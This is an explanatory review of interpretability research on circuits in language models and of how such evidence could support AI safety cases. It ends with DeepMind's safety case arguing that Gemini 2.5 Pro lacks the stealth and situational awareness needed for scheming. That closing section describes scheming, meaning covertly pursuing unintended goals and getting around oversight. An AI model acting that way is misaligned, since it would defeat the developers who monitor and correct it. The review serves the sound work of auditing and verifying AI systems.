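They applied the tests to six circuits, two of them in models compiled from short programs with Tracr.

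| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, in a small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test does not account for the size of the differences between the circuit and the model, so a circuit that always scores slightly below the model fails, while one that makes large errors in both directions could pass. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the test detected no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

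The IOI circuit's failure on minimality doesn't contradict the earlier result. Wang and colleagues could ablate other heads before testing a given one. Shi and colleagues instead removed one connection from an otherwise intact circuit, where a backup head's connections may well look useless. Still, Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness.

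The circuits did better in comparisons with random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that kept 90% of the model. Knocking out any of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than knocking out an equally large random set of connections from outside that circuit.

But when Shi and colleagues knocked out larger and larger parts of the model, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the IOI or greater-than circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a matched prompt with the key words changed, but not when they used zero ablation. Replacing every connection gives the model's normal output on the matched prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts. The components outside the circuit can then push the answer further in the wrong direction, as the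 118 other heads did on IOI sentences. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit by.

### One network, thousands of explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one circuit in a network can pass the same tests. They used networks small enough to try every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

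Méloux and colleagues ran every part of this network alone and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activity, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit. Such readings can describe quite different calculations. For instance, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not A and B" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps.

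They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that carried each algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each match by copying activations between inputs and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms matched perfectly, with a combined total of 159 different placements in the network, so the interventions couldn't determine which algorithm the network used.

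As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic tasks at once lowered the number of readings. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

There were so many circuits partly because a circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right outputs. A completeness test might rule out many of the 85. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues accept that having several explanations may be harmless if the goal is to predict or control the network. It becomes a problem for an auditor when the explanations lead to different predictions about a case that matters, such as what the model will do after an edit.

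These were toy networks, and language models may behave differently. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

### Does the search return the same circuit twice?

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a circuit search on slightly different data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated searches for the IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each.

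The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections found in both divided by the number found in either. Two circuits of ten connections that share seven score 7/13, or 0.54. The average across models and tasks was 0.56, and circuits in the Llama models were less stable than those in GPT-2 small. Oddly, circuits from newly generated or paraphrased prompts agreed better, at about 0.8.

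Some of the variation comes from the model. When the researchers measured each connection's effect in GPT-2 small exactly, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. Search methods usually estimate these effects from gradients to save time, and the standard deviation of the estimates often exceeded their average. If a method keeps only connections that score above some cutoff, small changes in the scores can produce a different circuit.

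The circuit found also depended on the search settings. In the chat version of Llama-3.2-1B, some reasonable settings produced IOI circuits that had almost nothing in common, and a circuit's overlap with the typical one was as low as 0.07. But these circuits had at most 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so they would have failed a faithfulness test.

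Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They caution that an unstable search does not prove that several circuits are equally correct. The instability may be noise that more data or better estimates would reduce.

### Circuits that recur, and circuits that belong to one task

A stable circuit may still reveal little about a particular task if the same circuit turns up for every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and in Qwen3-4B. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

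For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of components with the highest estimated effect. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They did this separately for heads and MLP layers and for individual MLP neurons, using two gradient-based search methods, EAP-IG and RelP. A circuit is consistent if it covers most of what the search finds on each prompt. To measure whether it is specific to its task, they calculated:

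specificity gap = accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated − average accuracy it loses when another task's circuit is ablated

| Circuit made of | Method | Median share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
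| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but barely specific to their tasks. On average, ablating another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits were much more specific, except on IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy. However, few of the same neurons recurred from prompt to prompt.

The gap for heads and MLP layers may be small partly because of a floor effect. Removing several whole MLP layers can ruin performance on almost any task, and if both ablations leave a model with little accuracy, the gap between them cannot be large.

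The overlap between circuits supports the same conclusion without relying on accuracy. The head-and-MLP circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of 0.23. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six of the circuits found by EAP-IG. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words in every task. Li and Subramani suggest that such components perform general functions that every task needs. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit were also used in a task about coloured objects, which they took as a sign of a shared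 algorithm. But addition and science questions also share most of their components, so overlap alone is poor evidence of a shared algorithm.

Components that appeared in one task's circuit but not another's were rarely specific to that task. Ablating them usually hurt other tasks at least as much. Addition was an exception, since ablating its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

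In two studies, the features learned by sparse autoencoders, a possible unit between a neuron and a layer, were little better than neurons for building circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of units as these features. Li and Subramani built circuits from such features in Gemma-2-2B, and these were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Li and Subramani tested no model above 4 billion parameters and no task that required a long answer, and larger models may have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

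### Models trained to have small circuits

Ordinary models may be too densely connected to contain simple circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. In the sparsest of these, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The search switched units on and off, held the switched-off units at their average activation, and optimized for accuracy and small size. At the same level of accuracy, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers ablated a circuit and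 left the rest of the model running, performance dropped severely.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

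In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced much of this in models trained on simple stories, then tested whether the circuits described what the models were doing. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to learn this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes.

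The circuits could also work differently from the full model. In one, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every word. It still passed on the right information, because the circuit kept only units that respond strongly to names. Other units responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

A third test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the pronoun that comes next should match the first name. Drori ran the search only on sentences whose two names had different genders. On these, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name, a rule that fails when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it can't have been relying on that rule. Many of the circuits did rely on it, and they gave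 the right pronoun a probability close to zero on those sentences.

So few units can suffice partly because, when most of the model is ablated, the final normalisation magnifies what the circuit still writes. When Drori froze the normalisation divisors at their values in the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy. Freezing made the circuits generalise better in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one.

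Drori used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, but now thinks mean ablation, which Gao and colleagues used, might have given more faithful ones. The results therefore cast doubt on the search method more than on the circuits OpenAI published. Drori does not take them as evidence against sparse training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

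A commenter on Drori's post suggested that the search goes wrong because, with thousands of units to choose from, it can ablate a combination whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. The commenter proposed ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the units outside the circuit, so that the search can't depend on one convenient combination.

Other tools for simplifying a model can mislead in a similar way. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that imitates a model's MLP layers using sparse features, each of which can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows, in a toy model whose mechanism is known, that the transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still produce the same output.

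It may also be possible to explain a sparse model without searching for a circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined nonzero weights one at a time and found that a substantial fraction were interpretable, far more than in dense models.

### Partial circuits can still predict

A circuit can correctly predict how the intact model behaves even if it is neither complete nor unique. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-2 small finds the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice, repeating the other name as well should confuse it. They inserted a sentence that names Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the clause in which John gives the milk. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone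 did not cause the errors.

Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary", which their account of the circuit does not cover.

Gao and colleagues made a less obvious prediction from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the average. The full model did start closing nested lists with too few brackets as the lists grew longer, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it use too many. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. These tests changed only the input, so the successful predictions can't be a side effect of ablation or of the search for the circuit.

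Sparse circuits have also guided interventions on a dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results show that the translated signal can control the dense model, though it could do so through a hidden pathway.

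Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and they don't expect to explain a leading model completely this way. They suggest instead training a sparse partner only on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal. They have so far tested bridges only on a four-layer dense model that writes Python.

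## Which methods find what single removals miss?

Ablating components one at a time can miss backups and interactions, and a circuit that works alone may leave out parts that the intact model uses. Several methods are meant to find what these tests miss by changing more of the model at once or by testing many combinations of changes. They usually require more computation than single ablations, and each supports only certain conclusions.

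### Removing components in groups

If several heads may perform the same function, an auditor can ablate them together and compare the damage with the sum of their separate effects. For the IOI name movers and backups, Gong and colleagues measured a joint loss of 1.30 logits, while the separate losses added up to 0.67. For random groups of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum.

A large joint loss is good evidence that the model needs something in the group, but it does not show which members matter.

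Group removals can also expose components that only look necessary. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with three components that each output 0 or 1. The network answers 1 if an odd number of them output 1. The first component copies the input that determines the right answer. The other two both copy a second input, so they always cancel. Removing one of this pair leaves the other uncancelled, which makes the answer wrong whenever their input is 1, but removing both leaves the answer correct. Single removals would therefore count all three components as necessary, although the first is enough by itself.

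The main difficulty is choosing the groups. Even the IOI circuit has too many subsets to test them all, so an auditor has to rely on what is known about the heads' roles or on a search that tests only some subsets.

### Freezing later components

An auditor can also ablate a head while freezing later components at their outputs from the intact run, to test whether those components had been compensating for the ablation. Path patching freezes heads in the same way to isolate a single path. Each test needs only a stored copy of the intact outputs and one more run.

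Freezing shows that a response mattered, but not what kind of response it was. With the name movers ablated, freezing the eight known backups caused a further loss of 0.57 logits. When Gong and colleagues instead froze the eight heads ranked highest by a gradient-based score, the loss was 1.36 logits, although none of those heads was a known backup. Freezing also prevents a head that opposes the answer from weakening, so a large loss does not identify a backup.

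Freezing can also hide an interaction. Take again the case in which head B copies head A and both outputs are 0 in the clean run, but with a different extra term in theory 2:

| Intervention | a | b | Theory 1: a + b | Theory 2: a + b + a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A to 2 and freeze B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A to 2 and let B recompute | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

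The two theories make the same predictions when B is frozen and differ only when B moves along with A. The earlier term, a × (b − a), is detectable only when B is frozen. Kadu and colleagues prove that on idealised connections of this kind, each design can miss an interaction that the other detects. The transport contrast detects both interactions because it sets both outputs directly.

### Looking for heads that matter only after a removal

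Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, looks for backups by measuring each head's effect twice. The researcher first ablates the head in the intact model, then ablates it again after removing a known set of heads. The score is the growth between the two:

growth = size of the head's effect with the known set removed − size of its effect with the known set working

The calculation needs four runs. The example below gives the logit difference in each, treating the eight backups as a single unit and the name movers as the known set.

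| | Backups working | Backups ablated | Effect of ablating the backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers working | 2.57 | 2.27 | 0.30 |
| Name movers ablated | 2.29 | 1.27 | 1.02 |

The effect grows by 0.72, which is also the cross-interaction between the two groups. Subtracting the 0.30 removes whatever importance the backups had already.

In practice, the method scores one head at a time and uses the whole output instead of the logit difference:

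size of effect = sum over all words of p × (v − average v)²

Here v is the change in a word's logit, and p is the word's probability in the intact model. The average is also weighted by p. Subtracting it removes any shift that is the same for every word, because such a shift doesn't change the probabilities. The researcher can compute the score without knowing the right answer. But squaring discards the direction of the effect, so a head that harms the answer more after the removal can also get a high score.

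The second measurement is necessary because of the blind spot that Gong and colleagues proved for a perfectly dormant backup. In their proof, the model's score is in effect

score = q + (1 − q) × b

where q is again 1 while the main heads work and 0 once they are gone, and b is the backup's activation. Another component, n, has the same activation as b, namely 1, but does not appear in the formula. While q is 1, the score is 1 whatever b and n do. Ablating either has no effect, and both have a gradient of zero. Any method that examines each component only in the intact model must therefore give them the same score. When q is 0, ablating b lowers the score from 1 to 0, while ablating n still does nothing.

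The IOI backups are not perfectly dormant, so measurements on the intact model can still carry some information about them.

In GPT-2 small, with the name movers as the known set, the method separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best conventional importance measure on the intact model, which is gradient-based, scored 0.665. Measuring each head's effect only after the removal scored 0.758. When Gong and colleagues applied the same before-and-after subtraction to the gradient-based measure, it scored 0.938, so most of the improvement comes from comparing effects before and after the removal rather than from how they measure an effect. The result was also stable across four kinds of ablation.

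The ranking depends on which heads the researcher removes first. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, Gong and colleagues chose the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. When they removed these sets first, the ranking's score averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Using an incomplete set is less of a problem, since removing just one name mover first gave a score of 0.94. Adding four unrelated heads to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.74.

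The score of 0.941 overstates how useful the method is for picking out individual heads. Only eight of the 141 candidates are known backups, and four of those are in the method's top eight. The other four heads in the top eight may include backups that the original study missed. Gong and colleagues made a second list using only measurements from the intact model. Two heads on it, L11H1 and L11H6, behaved like backups in later tests but are not on the original study's list.

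They also added the top eight heads to an IOI circuit that lacked the backups, and measured its incompleteness, meaning how differently the circuit and the full model respond when the name movers are ablated. The eight heads reduced incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. However, eight heads chosen only by the size of their effect after the removal reduced it to 0.18, although just one of them was a known backup. A circuit can evidently reproduce the model's response without containing the same backups.

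No list of known backups exists for eight other models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so Gong and colleagues removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten heads that the method chose. In every model, this did more damage than removing the four with ten random heads, ranging from 1.9 to 22 times as much. But choosing the ten heads with a gradient-based score, which needs no prior removal, worked slightly better on average, with 6.9 times the random damage against the method's 6.7. The test is also weak evidence that the method finds backups in larger models, because removing heads that were important all along would increase the damage too.

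Scoring all the heads took only about six seconds for GPT-2 small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B on one graphics processor. The larger obstacle is that the auditor must supply the first set of heads. An auditor who hasn't found the main heads, perhaps because backups hid their importance, can't use the method. If the auditor supplies the wrong heads, the method still produces a complete ranking.

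### Causal scrubbing

Conditional co-ablation searches for missing components. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced at Redwood Research in 2022, instead tests a full explanation. The researcher has to state which components matter and what information each one carries. The test then replaces everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant:

1. If the explanation says a component does not matter, the researcher replaces its output with its output on a random prompt.
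2. If it says a component carries only one fact about the prompt, the researcher takes its output from another prompt that shares that fact.
3. The researcher repeats this for the inputs to each component, working back from the answer to the text, and measures how much of the behaviour survives.

Suppose someone claims that the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on only the position of the first "John". To test this, an auditor would replace these heads' outputs with their outputs on a sentence that has unrelated names but the repeated name in the same place. According to the sum that Wang and colleagues fitted, the position signal would still contribute 2.31, but the name signal would contribute 0 instead of 0.99, so the logit difference would fall from 3.30 to 2.31. If the position were random too, the logit difference would average about zero. The claim therefore accounts for 70%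 of the behaviour, and the missing 30% suggests that the heads also carry the name.

Chan and colleagues prefer resampling to zero and mean ablation because a component may never produce a vector of zeros or averages, so performance can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Zero and mean ablation also remove ordinary variation that later components may depend on. But resampling can still make a correct explanation fail the test. Outputs from randomly chosen prompts bring in misleading information, a problem that optimal ablation tries to reduce, and outputs from several prompts can form a combination that no input would produce.

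Passing a scrubbing test doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. An explanation that omits a helpful head and an equally strong harmful one can keep the average score intact. If an explanation says that every detail of the prompt matters to every component, the only prompt that shares all those details is the original, so scrubbing changes nothing and the explanation passes without revealing anything. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) points out that scrubbing can test how faithful a simplified explanation is or measure the effect of chosen components, depending on how researchers score it.

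### Training parts to be removable in any combination

Causal scrubbing needs someone to propose an explanation first. Parameter decomposition tries to learn one by splitting up the model's weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a version that writes the weights as a sum of smaller pieces, called subcomponents, and learns to estimate how much the model needs each one on a given input. During training, it multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

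mask = g + (1 − g) × r

Here g is the estimated need for the subcomponent, from 0 to 1, and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask always lies between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0.8, the mask can fall as low as 0.8, and if g is 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1, so the subcomponent may be removed, shrunk or left intact. Training penalises any difference between the masked model's output and the original's, averaged over several random draws.

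This makes it harder to overlook redundancy. If either of two subcomponents can supply the answer alone, masking will sometimes shrink both at once and change the output, so giving both a g of 0 incurs a penalty in training. Training can still give one a g of 1 and the other a g of 0, because it also favors explaining each output with as few subcomponents as possible. Those values would reasonably describe what the intact model needs, but an auditor could not tell from them that the second subcomponent can take over from the first.

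Random masks can also miss rare failures. If 20 supposedly unneeded subcomponents cause an error only when all of their masks are below one half, a random draw finds the problem about once in a million tries. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) therefore developed an adversarial version that searches for masks that do damage. A commenter suggested a similar remedy for Drori's sparse circuits. The masks in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* can differ at every token position, so the method allows different parts of a prompt to use different subcomponents.

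Braun and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters, about half as many as GPT-2 small. They also decomposed its attention layers, which have been hard for other methods that learn their own units. In a post introducing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the developers called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but they have not yet shown that it works on one.

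Some early evidence suggests that the subcomponents are useful for editing. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, found that fine-tuning worked better when it changed only the one subcomponent whose description mentioned German exclusively. That is a single informal case, and a successful edit does not show that the decomposition is complete. Adversarial training does not show this either, because it tests only the masks it finds, on the text it uses.

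### What the methods with guarantees guarantee

Three methods from 2026 give formal guarantees for results about circuits, but the guarantees cover different things. Hadad and colleagues use mathematical proof, while *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) and Asiaee use statistics.

| Method | What it guarantees | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | The circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the full model's for every input, or every replacement value, in a stated range | An image classifier with 72 components |
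| Anani and colleagues | With 99.9% confidence, a component's place in the circuit survives a stated number of changes to the set of examples | GPT-2 small |
| Asiaee | With a chosen confidence, usually 95%, the average score over stated prompts and interventions lies within an interval | GPT-2 small |

### Proofs over a range of inputs

A circuit that matches the model on every tested image may stop matching after a tiny change to one of those images. To rule this out, Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and give both to a verifier, a program that calculates how far their outputs could differ anywhere in a range of inputs. They start with the whole network and test components one at a time, removing each only if the verifier can prove that the outputs stay close enough.

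They compared these circuits with ones the same search found when it used ordinary tests on a few images. The components were neurons in the digit classifier and image filters in the other three networks.

| Task | Components in the network | Ordinary circuits that held across the range | Average time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
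| Everyday objects | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

The proven circuits held in every case, by construction, and were only slightly larger. The ordinary search took less than a second.

A second kind of proof addresses the choice of ablation. The verifier checks the circuit against every set of values that the components outside it can take as the input varies over a range, instead of setting those components to zero or to a mean. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation passed this test only 33–63% of the time.

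Combining both kinds of proof can also make single removals more informative. If a circuit matches the model whatever allowed values the components outside it take, putting one of those components back can't break the match, because its real output is one of the allowed values. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under this condition, a search that removes one component at a time ends with a circuit from which no group can be removed either. The pair of cancelling components from their earlier example could not remain in the circuit after such a search.

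This result holds only if the network can reach every state made by mixing component outputs from different inputs in the range. Grant and colleagues' work on unnatural states suggests that trained models often don't meet this condition.

The same paper systematically tests groups of up to three neurons in the digit classifier to find those whose removal breaks the match. Every valid circuit must contain at least one neuron from each such group, so no valid circuit can be smaller than the smallest set of neurons that meets this requirement. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly that size, which proves that no smaller one exists.

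None of this has been applied to language models. The digit classifier has 10,479 parameters, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as GPT-2 small. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

### Guarantees that a circuit is stable

Anani and colleagues address the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they repeated circuit searches on resampled prompts. Their method works with any existing search. It deletes a random share of the examples, runs the search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. The method includes a component in the circuit if the search selects it in nearly every run, and leaves it out if the results vary too much between runs.

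The guarantee covers a number of edits to the example set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

number of edits = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the share of runs that must agree. With the values Anani and colleagues used for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single edit. To cover five edits at the same level of agreement, the method would need to delete about 89% of the examples in each run, which leaves little to search unless the set is large. Reusing calculations keeps the total computation to about 2.4 times that of one ordinary search.

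On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, discarding unstable connections did not hurt accuracy. The stable circuit answered every prompt correctly with 12.9% of the model's connections, while the circuit found by an ordinary search needed 30%.

A stable circuit can still be unfaithful, because a search that makes the same mistake every time will produce a stable circuit. In the image results, the full ResNet-101 classifier was right on 7% of a set of unusually difficult photographs, while the stable circuits scored 94%. Each circuit was built for one class and tested only on pictures of that class, so a circuit that always predicted its class would have scored 100%. A circuit that is right on so many images that the model gets wrong may be useful, but it does not describe how the model behaves on them.

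### Guarantees about an average

Asiaee keeps the usual patching experiments and asks how much a finite number of them can establish. The researcher first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1. The method then samples from them and calculates an interval for the true average. For a fixed number of runs n, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of

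average ± √(log(40) / 2n)

so an interval of ±0.05 needs 738 runs. This formula is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will overstate it. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. One version also narrows faster when the scores vary little, and in these experiments it typically needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than the simpler version.

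The researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, as long as the calculation gives those results less weight. This helps find failures but can make a good score slower to confirm. In one test, it raised the number of runs needed from 64 to 131. A researcher who tries many circuits and reports the best one needs a further correction.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Asiaee patched a circuit's clean outputs into corrupted runs and measured how much of the logit difference returned. For a 13-head circuit, 102 samples were enough to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, and 357 were enough for 95%. But 110 samples were also enough to establish 90% recovery for the three name movers alone. Their clean outputs already depend on what the earlier heads computed, so a high recovery does not show that a circuit includes everything the model needs to find the name.

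The score also counts any recovery above 100% as exactly 100%. If a circuit recovers 80% of the logit difference on half of the prompts and 200% on the other half, its certified average would be close to 90%, even though it doesn't match the model on any prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores vary widely between prompts, so its average could hide errors like these.

Asiaee says that the guarantee covers the estimate, not whether the explanation captures the model's real causal structure. The guarantee also depends heavily on the interventions in the claim. In a small digit classifier, Asiaee tested simplified versions of a 512-neuron layer by swapping neuron values between images. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best version, which kept 256 neurons, agreed with the original network 99% of the time. At a 50% chance, its agreement fell to 69%,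 and none of the simplified versions could be certified at 90%.

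## What evidence does a safety case need, and what have audits supplied?

A safety case connects test results to a decision about using a system. It consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, for example that a model cannot perform some harmful action. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. The paper lists seven kinds of evidence that a developer could offer, including mechanistic evidence, which comes from inside the model.

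Developers sometimes leave out the argument that connects a safety case's evidence to its claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes a published template that attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". A reader can't tell why passing the tests offered as evidence would rule out every new kind of attack.

Reviewers look for defeaters, which are possibilities that would break the argument if they were true. A defeater may show that the claim is false, or only that the evidence gives no good reason to believe it. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and reviewing safety cases, requires that no credible doubt remain that could change the conclusion. If the developer can't remove a doubt, someone has to assess the remaining risk and openly accept it.

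### A claim about a disabled component

Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot do X, which might be giving useful help with a weapon, because the developer has disabled component C. The evidence is that the model did X on many of 200 test prompts while C was working and on none of them after C was ablated. The full argument has four steps before the conclusion:

1. On the test prompts, the model stopped doing X when C was ablated.
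2. It stopped because it lost what C normally contributes.
3. Nothing else in the model can make up for that loss.
4. The test prompts represent everything the model will meet in use.

Only the first step is a measurement. The experiments on isolated components supply defeaters for the other three.

| Defeater | How the claim could fail | A measured case that makes it credible |
|---|---|---|
| A backup | Another component does C's job on some inputs, or learns to after more training | In Pythia-410M, the repair after ablating certain heads varied widely between tokens |
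| A poorly chosen ablation value | The replacement vector stopped X, and the loss of C's information did not | For the median component of GPT-2 small, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as the least harmful constant |
| An interaction | C is essential only while the other components stay as they are | In GPT-2 small, the heads outside the IOI circuit help the right answer while the circuit works and harm it once the circuit is ablated |
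| An unnatural state | Later layers fail at X because they receive a state that no input produces | Three common interventions pushed models with 7 to 8 billion parameters outside their natural range |
| Untested inputs | The model can do X by a route that the test prompts don't use | In five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, a task's neuron circuit covered about 4% of what the search found for a typical prompt |

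A backup causes less trouble here than for an auditor who wants to know whether C matters. If the backup takes over at once, the model keeps doing X and the developer sees that the ablation has failed. A backup threatens the claim when it stays weak on the test prompts but works on others.

The ablation value and the unnatural state can each make the model fail at X while it still has everything it needs to do X. A little further training might then adapt the later layers to the missing output, and X could return although C is still disabled. The developer also has to disable C in the deployed model in the same way as in the test. If the test used mean ablation and the developer instead deletes C's weights, the result is only weak evidence about the deployed model, because deletion is equivalent to zero ablation.

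More prompts help with some of these doubts and not with others. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, weigh evidence by asking whether it would be more expected if the claim were true than if it were false. If the model really cannot do X, it is certain to fail on all 200 prompts. If it has another route to X that works on a random 1% of such prompts, the chance that all 200 miss it is

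0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The result is therefore about 7.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if this route exists. But suppose the other route responds only to a kind of prompt that the developer left out, such as requests in another language. The model is then certain to pass whether or not the route exists, and another thousand prompts of the same kind would add no evidence.

The claim about "head 6 in layer 9" also applies to only one set of weights, and the next round of training may move that head's function elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues raise a similar problem about claims that a model lacks an ability, because the developer is often working to add the skills whose absence makes the model safe. They want every safety case to include an argument about which observations would invalidate it.

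### A published safety case under review

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for using Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. It concerns scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. The core of the argument is short:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
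- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth here means a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it. Situational awareness is its ability to reason about itself and its deployment. DeepMind supported the first premise with literature and its own threat analysis, and the second with five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

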